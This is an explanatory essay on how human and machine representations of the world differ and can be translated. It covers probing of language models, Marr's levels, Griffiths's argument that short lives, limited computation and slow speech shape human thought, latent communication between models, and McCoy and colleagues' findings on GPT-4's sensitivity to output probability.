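# Human and machine representations of the world: how they differ, how one can be translated into the other, and whether AI can understand human minds

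## What a representation is, and what translating one involves

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can deal with the same world using different internal descriptions of it. A radiologist and a computer program may find the same tumours on the same scans, even though she looks for shapes she was trained to name and the program does arithmetic on numbers that have no names. Researchers study how far such descriptions differ and whether anyone can translate one into the other, for example whether the radiologist could learn what the program responds to, or whether a program could build an accurate model of what she thinks.

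Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists do not all mean the same thing by "representation". In *Use and usability*, a collaboration across these fields, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) concede that no single concept may satisfy all of them. They do find a recurring theme, that a representation carries information and is useful to the system that has it. A workable definition based on this theme is that a *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to stand for that thing. For example, a commuter's memory of the way to the station corresponds to the streets, and she uses it to find her way even when fog hides them.

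Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs built from layers of simple units that pass numbers from one layer to the next, with connection strengths that training adjusts. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. The level meters on a sound engineer's desk are comparable: at any instant they show a row of readings, and a different song produces a different row. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that stands for an item, so that one can compare items by distance. Latitude and longitude do this for towns. A *feature* is a property that a network encodes, often as a direction in the space of its activations, much as "further north" is one direction on a map wherever one starts. (Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that practitioners also use "feature" for the internal state that does the encoding.)

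An *ontology* is the set of things and properties a system uses to model the world. A gardener's ontology contains weeds, but a botanist's need not, because nothing in the plants themselves separates weeds from the rest. A botanist who wanted to report on weeds would first have to describe what gardeners want. A dictionary is enough to translate between two systems that differ only in their labels, but not between systems that differ in ontology.

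### When a state counts as a representation

Language models are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions under which a pattern of activations in such a model represents a property. The pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

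Information has an exact meaning here. Yetman defines it as mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise at learning the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once Y is known. Suppose that fires break out on half of all days and that smoke rises on exactly those days. Then a look at the sky removes all uncertainty about fire, which amounts to one bit. If smoke came and went regardless of fires, the look would remove none. The measure is symmetrical, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, although nobody would say that a fire represents its smoke.

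Correlation alone is therefore too broad a criterion for representation. Baker and colleagues give the example of heart rate, which varies with excitement and so carries information about it, but does not represent it in the richer sense in which a brain represents a room. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) argues that smoke does not represent fire because, although it indicates fire, it does nothing relevant within a broader system.

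Correlation also doesn't settle what a state is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Intuitively, the person has mistaken the horse for a dog. But the state correlates with both dogs and horses in poor light, so on a purely correlational account it represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is correct both times. Prism glasses raise the same problem. Baker and colleagues describe a wearer who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Her visual system carries as much information about the object as before, because the distortion is regular, but she is wrong about where the object is. On Fred Dretske's view, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, a state carries the information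 that something is so only if it is so. Information in this sense is never false, so explaining error requires something else.

One influential reply is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even if other things sometimes trigger it. In the classical version of this theory, states get their functions from evolution, which makes the theory hard to apply to AI systems, since they did not evolve. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's later account, in which learning and feedback can also give a state its function, provided that the state reliably helps guide successful behaviour. States in a trained network can meet that requirement, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular state does.

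Yetman illustrates the condition of use with a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates by the map uses its information about the streets, while someone who can only mop up spilled milk with it does not, even though the map carries the same information in both cases. Williams (2025) applies a similar test to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A match between the structure of a model's internal states and that of some part of the world can give those states content only if the model's use of the match explains its success at a task.

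*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how to test each of Harding's conditions. Experimenters first train a probe, a small separate program that tries to predict the property from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information. They then erase that information, and a drop in the model's performance indicates that the model was using it. Finally, they shift the activations so that the probe's prediction comes closer to the truth. If the model now does better, the original activations were misrepresenting the property. A successful probe alone proves little, because it may find information that the model never uses, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns. That survey cites a study by Li and colleagues that went beyond probing. They trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found the state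 of the board encoded in its activations, and showed that altering this encoding affected the model's behaviour.

Philosophers disagree about the third condition, the possibility of error, and Yetman leaves it out of his list. He points out that a driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well as long as she keeps to them. The map's accuracy explains neither result unless we also know how the driver uses it. This is a good argument against using a system's failures to identify representations. But Fodor still has a reason to require the possibility of error, because without it a state would be about whatever happens to cause it.

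### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to say where two systems agree and where they part. Marr (1982) took a supermarket cash register as his example and described it at three levels. The top level states what problem the device solves and why: it adds, because the rules that shoppers expect of a bill (the order of the goods makes no difference, an item returned for a refund costs nothing) are the rules of addition. The middle level gives the representation and the procedure, for instance decimal digits, which the machine adds from the right, carrying as it goes. At the bottom is the physical machinery. (An earlier scheme, by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, with a separate one for the step at which a procedure is committed to particular mechanisms.)

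A cash register that works in decimal digits, another that works in binary, and a child who adds with a pencil from right to left and carries all solve the same problem and produce the same totals. The child and the decimal register also share a procedure, though one runs on neurons and the other on wires. The two registers may have the same kind of circuits, but one represents thirty-seven as 37 and the other as 100101.

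Marr observed that any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. For example, decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, while binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two. Roman numerals can represent the same numbers but make multiplication much harder. Two systems can therefore hold the same information but differ in which tasks are easy for them, which is one reason to expect minds and machines with different representations to have different strengths.

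Lower levels of description constrain higher ones, but not the reverse. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sorting a list of names. A full description of the machinery fixes which procedure is running, and the procedure fixes which problem gets solved. But several procedures can sort the list, and each can run on a laptop or be done by hand with index cards. A brain and a chip could therefore share a representation despite their different materials, and a person and a program could give all the same answers without sharing any representation.

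*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. The top level is unusually well known for a language model, because people wrote down the training objective, which is to predict the next piece of text. The paper cites a test by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. A person who counts one letter at a time has no reason to find 30 easier. These results are weak evidence of what newer models can do, but they show how a person and a model given the same question may be solving different problems.

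### Behaviour, similarity, translation and understanding

Discussions of whether machines "think like us" often slide between four claims that need separate evidence.

Two systems behave similarly when they give similar outputs for similar inputs. A look-up table, which is a stored list of questions and answers, could produce any finite set of these input-output pairs without needing to represent the subject. But a table cannot answer questions it does not contain. Yetman gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12. Li and colleagues tested their Othello model for this weakness by retraining it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, then testing it on ordinary games. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the model with the full training set. This makes a memorised list a very poor explanation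 of the model's performance, though Yetman does not count such a result as proof of representation.

Two systems have similar representations when the relations among their internal states are similar. For example, both might treat robins as close to sparrows and far from lorries. Researchers have several ways to measure this similarity, but it does not determine what the states stand for. An experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Yetman describes, illustrates this. They showed a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three best guesses 34% of the time. Next they rotated the colour space, so that each name went with a different code but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, against 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. It could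 evidently use the pattern of relations even without the usual links between names and codes. The original and rotated colour charts have the same structure, but "orange" refers to a different colour on each. Landau and Keren raise the same objection to the inference that AI models have captured the structure of reality because many of them resemble one another.

A translator is a procedure that takes a state of one system and returns the state or sentence of another that has the same content. For the two colour charts, the translator is the rotation, and without it nobody can translate a single colour, however alike the charts are. By contrast, a simple rule converts XXXVII into 37, although the two notations behave quite differently in arithmetic. A translator succeeds if the receiving system can use the output. Baker and colleagues describe a test of this called neural stitching, in which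 researchers feed the activations of one model into the later layers of another and measure how far the second model's performance falls. A small loss means that the two models had compatible representations, but it doesn't show whether a different translation would also have passed.

To say that a system understands is a stronger claim still. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English and answers questions in Chinese by looking up the replies. Searle held that the man understands none of the replies, even though they are good. Critics dispute what this implies about the system as a whole, but the case shows why understanding can't simply be defined as correct output. Yetman argues that language models have representations but stays neutral on whether those representations amount to understanding.

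### The two directions of translation

One direction of translation is putting a machine's internal states into human terms. The Othello model is an easy case because people already have the concept of a board position, so researchers knew what to look for and could check what they found. Translation is harder when a network represents something people have no word for, because researchers can only probe for properties that somebody has thought of.

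Translation also runs in the other direction, from human minds into a machine's model of them. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, study an everyday case, the automated loan decision. The bank's system turns each applicant into a fixed list of features and decides on that list alone. If one of the features is time in the current job, a person who has just changed jobs is rated poorly, even when the change has no bearing on her ability to repay. Elstner and Potthast propose measuring the distance between the list and the applicant's own description of herself. Their test collection holds 30,000 synthetic descriptions derived from an old German credit dataset, so researchers can use it to test whether a method spots mismatches, but not to measure how often banks misdescribe real applicants. As Elstner and Potthast acknowledge, a self-description is also a representation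 of the person, and people can be mistaken about themselves.

The two tasks differ in what the translator can observe and change. Anyone with a network's weights, the numbers set by training, can read every activation, change it and run the same input again. Researchers can't do this with a brain. Baker and colleagues point out that stimulating or silencing nerve cells often affects whole regions at once, and that researchers observe the rest of the system only imperfectly. A machine's model of a person therefore has to be based mostly on what the person says and does, with brain recordings as a partial supplement.

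## The argument that short lives, small brains and slow speech shape human thought

The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths looks for the difference between people and machines at Marr's top level of analysis, which concerns what problem a system solves and why. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he argues that human problems have features in common because everyone has a short life, a single brain and a slow way of telling others what they know. A mind suited to such problems will have particular habits, such as learning from very few examples. A machine with different limits may not need those habits and so may think differently, a possibility Griffiths discusses in a 2026 essay.

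The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The problems that human minds have to solve share three limits: limited time, limited computation and limited communication.
2. Minds adapt to the problems they face.
3. Several traits that people associate with human intelligence are therefore responses to these limits. Limited time calls for rapid learning, and limited computation calls for splitting problems into subgoals. Limited communication calls for language, teaching and cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones found out.

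The limits are connected, since someone who lived for ten thousand years would have less need of teachers. In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Griffiths treats finite lifespans and finite computation as basic, and says they raise the further question of how to solve problems too large for any one individual.

### One lifetime of data

Griffiths puts a human life at less than a million hours of experience. (A century is about 877,000 hours, and people sleep through roughly a third of them.) *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20. A large language model trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many. Reading a chatbot's training text aloud would take tens of thousands of years, according to a summary of Griffiths's book *The Laws of Thought* in Next Big Idea Club's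 *What AI Can Teach You About Your Brain*, whereas a child speaks fluently in under ten. Word counts are an imperfect measure of the gap in experience because they leave out everything a child sees and touches.

A few examples are always compatible with many conclusions. A child who hears "dog" as a Dalmatian walks past could take the word to mean Dalmatians, animals or anything with spots. Researchers call everything that influences a learner's conclusions, apart from the data, its *inductive bias*. The less data a learner has, the more its conclusions depend on its inductive bias.

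Bayes' rule gives this an exact form. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d).

Here P(h), the prior, is the probability the learner gave the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(d|h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The inductive bias lies in the prior and in the choice of which hypotheses to consider.

Suppose that every crate of peaches at a market is all ripe, all unripe, or half and half. A regular customer knows that growers usually fill a crate from one tree on one day, so she assigns the three cases probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. She bites into one peach and it is ripe. This was certain if the crate is all ripe and had an even chance if it is mixed, so the probability that the whole crate is ripe is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. A newcomer who expects mixed crates might start from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. After the same bite he reaches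 only 0.2, and he would need seven ripe peaches in a row to be at least as confident as she was after one. A bias like hers speeds up learning only when it suits the surroundings, and it would mislead her at a stall that mixes its crates.

Griffiths suggests that a suitable bias could come from metalearning, or learning how to learn. In the inner loop of metalearning, a learner picks up one task from a few examples. In the outer loop, experience of many tasks changes the state in which the learner starts the next one. For example, a cook who has worked in twenty kitchens can learn a new menu in a day. Learning the menu is the inner loop, and the years of moving between kitchens are the outer loop.

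In a common version for neural networks, the inner loop takes a step

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the starting weights, L for the error on the new task, ∇L for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α for the size of the step. The outer loop then adjusts θ so that the error after the step, L(θ′), is as low as possible on average across many tasks. The starting weights do the work of a prior. In people, evolution and childhood could both serve as outer loops, and the formalism alone can't tell us how much each contributes.

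A short life also limits how much exploring is worthwhile. Suppose a fisher's usual spot yields 5 fish a day. An untried spot yields 10 fish every day with probability 0.2, and otherwise none. The new spot yields 2 fish on average on the first day, so by trying it she gives up 3 fish on average. If the spot is good, she gains 5 fish on each later day, and if not, she goes back to the old one, so the average gain is 1 fish per later day. Trying the new spot is therefore worthwhile only if more than 3 days follow. Her prior also matters. If she had put the chance of a good spot at 0.1, she would give up 4 fish on average on the first day and gain half a fish per later day, so she would need more than 8 later days to come out ahead. A learner with little time can't test everything and needs good guesses about what is worth testing.

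### One brain to think with

A person can't add a second brain to work on a hard problem, the way a company can rent more computers. The small capacity of working memory, which keeps a few items available for immediate use, is one sign of how tight this limit is. Signers can repeat a sequence of about 4 to 5 signs, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, and the span for three-syllable spoken words is similar, although it varies with the language, the material and the method of measurement.

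Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate how quickly people can turn information into behaviour. They calculate how much uncertainty a person resolves each second by choosing among possible actions. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Rates for other activities are of the same order. A champion who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second, and another who memorised a shuffled pack of cards managed about 18. People in simple laboratory tests, who press the key that matches a flashing light, manage about 5. The senses collect about a billion bits per second.

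These estimates depend on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. It also notes that the estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed task interfaces. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, which include much of the learning and deliberate problem solving that Griffiths's argument is largely about.

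It may not cover learning that happens without awareness. Zheng and Meister consider experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Even if the kittens' brains fully adapted to seeing contours within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 degrees, they would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Some unconscious adaptation therefore requires little information. The example doesn't rule out richer kinds, which Zheng and Meister consider conceivable, though they know of no convincing proposal for one.

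"Small brains" is a poor name for this limit. Zheng and Meister calculate that the connections in a human brain could store up to about 50 terabytes, thousands of times more than a person could learn at the rates they measure. They also note that the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, has enough nerve cells for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Yet people think about one thing at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. There is good evidence that deliberate thought is slow and serial, but nobody has explained why.

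Whatever the cause, someone who can follow only one line of thought has to decide which thoughts are worth having. Classical decision theory ignores this problem. It tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability), however long it takes to work out which action that is. As Griffiths's talk *Humans* (2019) points out, no real organism or computer can meet that standard. *Rational metareasoning* replaces it with a choice among ways of thinking, weighing the expected benefit of each computation against its cost. An agent picks the strategy s that maximises

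E[U(s)] − C(s),

where E[U(s)] is the expected utility of acting on the result and C(s) is the cost of computing it.

Suppose a courier has a day's deliveries to plan. Comparing every possible route would give her a plan worth 100 to her, minus 60 for the time and effort. Splitting the city into districts and planning each one separately would give her a plan worth 90, minus 15. Guessing would give her one worth 50, minus 1.

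| Strategy | Net value | If computing is ten times cheaper | If computing costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every route | 40 | 94 | −80 |
| Plan by district (subgoals) | 75 | 88.5 | 45 |
| Guess | 49 | 49.9 | 47 |

Under the original penalty for computation, the courier does best to plan by district. An agent with the same deliveries and goals but a much smaller penalty should compare every route. If the penalty triples, perhaps because the van leaves in two minutes, the courier should guess.

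Subgoals save so much effort because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. A driver choosing among three roads at each of 12 junctions faces 3¹², or 531,441, routes. If she decides to pass through a particular town after the sixth junction, she has to compare only 3⁶ routes to the town and 3⁶ from it, which is 1,458 in total. But she will miss the best route if it doesn't pass through the town.

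People who solve Rubik's cubes make the same trade-off. Griffiths notes that human methods take about 50 moves, although no position needs more than 20. The methods are longer, but a person can learn and carry them out because they work in stages, and at each stage the solver can ignore most of the remaining problem.

The same reasoning applies to a single further thought. Its value is the expected utility of the best action after thinking, minus that of the best action now, minus the utility lost by thinking. Suppose the main road to work takes 30 minutes, and a back road takes 50 minutes on market days and 20 on other days. A driver who thinks today is equally likely to be a market day or not should take the main road, since the back road averages 35 minutes. But if she could remember which it is with a minute's effort, her average drive would fall to 25 minutes, so the thought would save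 5 minutes and take 1. If remembering took 6 minutes, she should take the main road without trying to remember.

Deciding what to think about also takes thought, and an agent that calculated the effort required for every calculation would never act. In the 2019 talk, Griffiths treats the choice of computations as a sequence of decisions, a kind of problem that researchers in reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, already have methods for. An agent could then learn from experience which ways of thinking tend to work well, without having to work it out each time.

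This approach can make sense of some apparent irrationality, such as people overestimating the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes. Griffiths suggests that people judge a risky choice by imagining a few possible outcomes. Someone with time for only a few would usually miss a rare disaster if she imagined each outcome as often as it really happens. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, she would need 38 imagined trials to be 99.9% sure of picturing the bullet at least once. According to a statistical result, she does better to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its utility, good or bad. If a swim carries a one-in-a-million risk of a shark attack, and an attack is a million times as bad as the swim is good, half of her imagined outcomes should involve a shark. She will greatly overestimate how often sharks attack, but her judgement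 of whether to swim will vary less from one occasion to the next.

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) extend this reasoning across psychology and argue that it reconciles people's most impressive abilities with their seeming irrationality. But the reasoning does not explain every mistake. In the discussion after the talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod raised the case of people who eat too much sugar and fat although they know it is bad for them. Griffiths replied that he was not claiming to explain all suboptimal behaviour this way.

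### A slow channel between minds

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that languages convey information at about 39 bits per second despite large differences in how fast people speak them. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), the researchers recorded ten native speakers in each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. They multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which ranged from 5 to 8 bits. Speakers of languages with less informative syllables talk faster. Reaching 39 bits per second takes nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, but fewer than five at 8 bits each.

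The figure of 39 bits per second probably overstates how much a listener learns. Coupé and colleagues counted a syllable as less informative if the previous syllable made it easy to predict, but listeners can also predict syllables from the rest of the sentence and from the topic. Coupé and colleagues acknowledge this in their methods section, as Zheng and Meister note. Zheng and Meister estimate 13 bits per second, based on a comfortable narration speed of 160 words a minute. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) reports that Bergey and DeDeo also estimate about 13 bits per second at the level of words. The higher estimate concerns distinguishing sounds, while the lower ones concern the less predictable content of the message.

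If deliberate thought runs at about 10 bits per second, then speech, at 13 bits per second, roughly keeps up with it, and communication may not be a separate limit. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that a person with electrodes in the brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and could just as well use a telephone.

Speech is too slow to pass on everything a person takes in over a lifetime. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Dictating all of it at 13 bits per second would take about 77 years, while a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer the same amount in just over five minutes. People therefore have to share knowledge in small, selected pieces, and the recipient has to reconstruct the rest.

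Griffiths uses the *particle filter* to model how a population can learn more than any of its members could. A particle filter is a statistical method that represents uncertainty with a limited number of guesses, or particles. When new data arrive, the method weights each guess by how well that guess predicted the data, then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights, so it copies good guesses often and drops many bad ones. In the cultural version, each person is a particle who holds one hypothesis, tests it against the data of her own lifetime, and may or may not pass it on.

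Suppose half of a village's 100 farmers follow one rule for when to sow and half follow another. In each generation, the first rule gives the observed harvests a probability of 0.6 and the second gives them 0.4. If children copy adults in proportion to how well each adult's rule predicted the harvests, the village will on average split 60 to 40 after one generation, 69 to 31 after two and 77 to 23 after three. An immortal farmer who remembered all three generations of harvests and applied Bayes' rule would give the first rule a probability of 0.77. The village reaches the same answer although nobody has seen all the data and each child learns only one bit, which of the two rules to follow.

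Copying can also fail in this model. Children who can't tell which rules worked will copy the wrong people. And if the last farmer who follows a rule dies without passing it on, copying alone will never bring the rule back, however good it was. Small communities are more likely to lose rules this way.

Experiments described by Xie and Alanwar provide direct evidence that limits on communication shape language. Researchers taught an artificial language to one person, whose output became the lesson for the next person, and so on along a chain. The language became more structured and easier to learn, though nobody designed it to. Languages built from reusable parts appeared only when they had to be both compressible and expressive. If people didn't need to tell things apart, the easiest language to learn would have a single word for everything.

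Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, tested a more precise version of the idea. They measured *predictive information*, the mutual information between the past and future of a sequence. This is roughly how much a listener must remember of what she has heard to predict what comes next. In simulations, codes that kept predictive information low split messages into roughly independent parts and expressed each part in one place, as "red square" has one word for the colour and one for the shape. Real languages also had lower predictive information than comparison versions in their sounds, word forms, sentence structure and word meanings.

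It is less clear whether slow speech also shapes thought. Xie and Alanwar review evidence that people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other minds. Adults can evidently think about these things without the language system. But learning a language seems to affect perception. Russian has separate words for two blues, and Russian speakers tell those blues apart faster, though the advantage disappears if they do a verbal task at the same time. The aphasia evidence also doesn't show how much language helped those people acquire their ideas, and Griffiths's claims about teaching and culture are mostly about acquiring ideas.

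### Whether the limits explain enough

Griffiths concedes that all animals have finite lives and brains, and that none can copy its memories into another animal. These shared limits alone can't explain why people have science and chimpanzees don't. Xie and Alanwar report that elephants address one another with individual calls and that Japanese tits combine calls in a fixed order. But they know of no species except humans that has built a shared code with tens of thousands of entries, combined the entries by rule and maintained the code across generations. Explaining that difference requires something besides the shared limits, perhaps the ability to learn new sounds, which is rare among mammals and at most rudimentary in other primates.

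Griffiths can partly answer this by pointing out that he is comparing people with machines. A difference in limits between people and computers could explain why a person solves a problem in stages while a computer searches exhaustively, even if a crow shares the person's limits. This defence works better for rapid learning and subgoals, which other animals may well share, than for language and cumulative culture.

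Another challenge to the premise that minds adapt to their problems is that evolution modifies what already exists, which can leave a species with a poor design. Zheng and Meister offer a possible example. Early nervous systems steered animals towards food and away from danger, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. If human thought reuses that machinery, people may think about one thing at a time because they inherited this restriction, and the demands of chess or conversation may have little to do with it.

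Metareasoning can answer part of this objection. It concerns how best to use the computations available, so it doesn't matter whether evolution built the machinery well. The adaptation doesn't have to be genetic either, since people can learn better strategies or be taught new ones. Axelrod's example was calculus, which lets a student think about rates of change in ways that an untrained person can't. The premise is more plausible as a claim about how people use their brains than as a claim that evolution gave them the best possible brains.

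Bodies, emotions and social life may matter as much as the three limits. Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, agree that scarce resources push the brain towards abstraction and towards breaking problems into parts. But they emphasise that infants explore out of their own motivation, learn about forces by handling things, and pick up language from people who respond to them. Xie and Alanwar discuss deaf children in Nicaragua who turned home-made sign systems into a structured language within two cohorts of pupils at a newly expanded school. The children had faced the same limits on communication before they met, but they produced the language only after they formed a community.

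Griffiths can count social learning as part of the response to limited communication, but motivation is harder to fit in. The formula E[U(s)] − C(s) includes a utility U, but short lives and slow speech don't determine what a person values. If two people had identical limits, but one loved her children and the other wanted only to win at chess, they would notice different things and need different concepts. An explanation of human concepts therefore has to cover human wants and feelings as well as human limits.

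The account could also be made to fit any trait after the fact. In the courier example, changing the penalty for computation was enough to make each of the three strategies the best one. A researcher who chose the penalty after watching the courier could call any behaviour rational. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the penalty separately, or predict how behaviour will shift when it changes. For instance, if they increase the penalty for planning by adding time pressure, the courier should move from districts to guesses, and if she doesn't, the model is wrong.

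Futrell and Hahn's study comes closer to this standard than most of the evidence, because they gave a mathematical definition of the quantity to be minimised and compared real languages with baselines that could have scored better. Xie and Alanwar report a similar result for colour words, which in more than a hundred languages come close to the best possible compromise between a small vocabulary and precise communication. Both findings are about language. For subgoals and rapid learning, the models in this section show that such habits would make sense under human limits, but not that the limits produced them.

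## Whether machines without those limits reason differently

Griffiths argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that if human habits of thought are responses to short lives, single brains and slow speech, a machine without those limits does not need those habits. Engineers can give a computer more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime, add processors when a problem is hard, and copy what one machine has learned into another. He therefore suggests that AI systems may lack some of the traits people associate with intelligence and still be intelligent in a different way.

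The inference shows only that machines need not think as people do. Someone who moves from a one-room flat to a large house no longer needs a folding bed but may well keep it. To show that machines do think differently, researchers would also have to show that the machines lack those limits and that nothing else leads them to adopt human habits.

### Which limits machines escape

Machines clearly learn from more data than people do, and not only from text. AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human players of the board game Go, trained on several human lifetimes of simulated play. The amount of data depends mostly on the budget, so engineers can often make up for a poor inductive bias by collecting more, which a child can't do.

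But spending more doesn't help when the data don't exist. Griffiths mentions cosmology, where observations are scarce, and software that has to adapt to each new user. An assistant may have trained on more text than anyone could read and still have little data about a new user, so it needs a good inductive bias about people, as a new colleague does.

Machines can usually compute more easily than people, but their time and computing power are still limited. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, points out that when language models work together by exchanging text, the sender has to produce its message one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and the receiver has to process it, so the computation needed grows with the length of the messages and the number of rounds. A program that steers a car also has to decide before the car reaches the junction. In terms of rational metareasoning, the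 machine's penalty for computation is usually smaller than a person's, but it can be large enough to make shortcuts worthwhile.

Machines differ most from humans in communication. Copying a trained network's weights creates a second system with everything the first one learned, and one system can learn from experience that many machines gather at the same time. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may not be a bad outcome for a system that can transfer its data to another copy.

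Most groups of language models still communicate in words. Liu reviews 18 methods that replace the words with the models' internal states. A token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, because the model picks it from a fixed vocabulary. The list of numbers the model uses to pick that token has room for more than 40,000 bits. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of internal states, because a message can contain many tokens and the larger figure is the list's capacity, not the amount of useful information in it.

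Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, built and tested one such channel. As a language model reads, it stores some intermediate results for each token at each layer in a *key-value cache*, which it uses whenever it produces another token. In their system, two different models read the same question. A small network converts the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use and adds it to the receiver's own. They trained only this network, on half a million examples.

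On four sets of multiple-choice questions, the receiver scored between 3.1 and 5.4 percentage points higher, depending on the sender, than when the sender wrote out its analysis in words. It was also 2.5 times faster on average. With one pair of models, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens of advice, while converting the cache took 0.09 seconds. (Even the slow method is fast by human standards, since 80 tokens is perhaps 60 words, which take more than 20 seconds to say at a comfortable pace.)

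Not all of this gain came from sharing knowledge. Fu and colleagues also trained the receiver by itself on the same data, and connected it to a copy of itself. Averaged over the four tests, the receiver scored 41.5% after training alone, 46.4% when connected to its own copy and 48.0% when connected to a different model, so most of the improvement over training alone didn't depend on a second model's knowledge. The sender's converted cache could supplement the receiver's own reading of the question but not replace it. When it replaced the receiver's own cache, the average fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

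The method also needs a trained converter between the models, and a sender that has misunderstood the question can mislead the receiver. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, add that the method works only if both models are given the same text, whereas cooperating programs usually have different information. Their converter sends a summary of the information the receiver lacks. In early experiments, it was 8.5 times faster than sending text and more accurate. *Agent Primitives* (2026) avoids conversion by testing only agents that run on the same model.

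Copies of one model can share what they know almost without loss, but two different models need a trained translator. Griffiths's premise about communication is therefore much more likely to hold for copies. Liu notes that people can't read the internal states that models exchange, and that they need readable messages to find faults and check for safety. This is a reason to keep machines using words even when they don't need to, so the limits of human overseers may shape how machines communicate.

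### Limits of the machines' own

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues, including Griffiths, apply Griffiths's reasoning to the pressures that machines do face. They compare this to explaining an animal's memory by how it feeds. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, and they do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food.

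Language models are trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues expected this training to affect how models perform even on tasks where prediction is irrelevant. A model might do better when the right answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even if the task has exactly one right answer and its frequency shouldn't matter.

They tested this on GPT-4 and an older model. One task was to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order. Another was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. In article swapping, the model had to exchange each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. GPT-4 was more accurate in every case when the right answer was likely text:

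| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Turning Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Decoding the 13-place cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |

McCoy and colleagues changed one word in some ordinary sentences to make them odd, then enciphered them. GPT-4's mistakes in decoding them included turning "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own", and a plan to collaborate with otters into a plan to collaborate with others.

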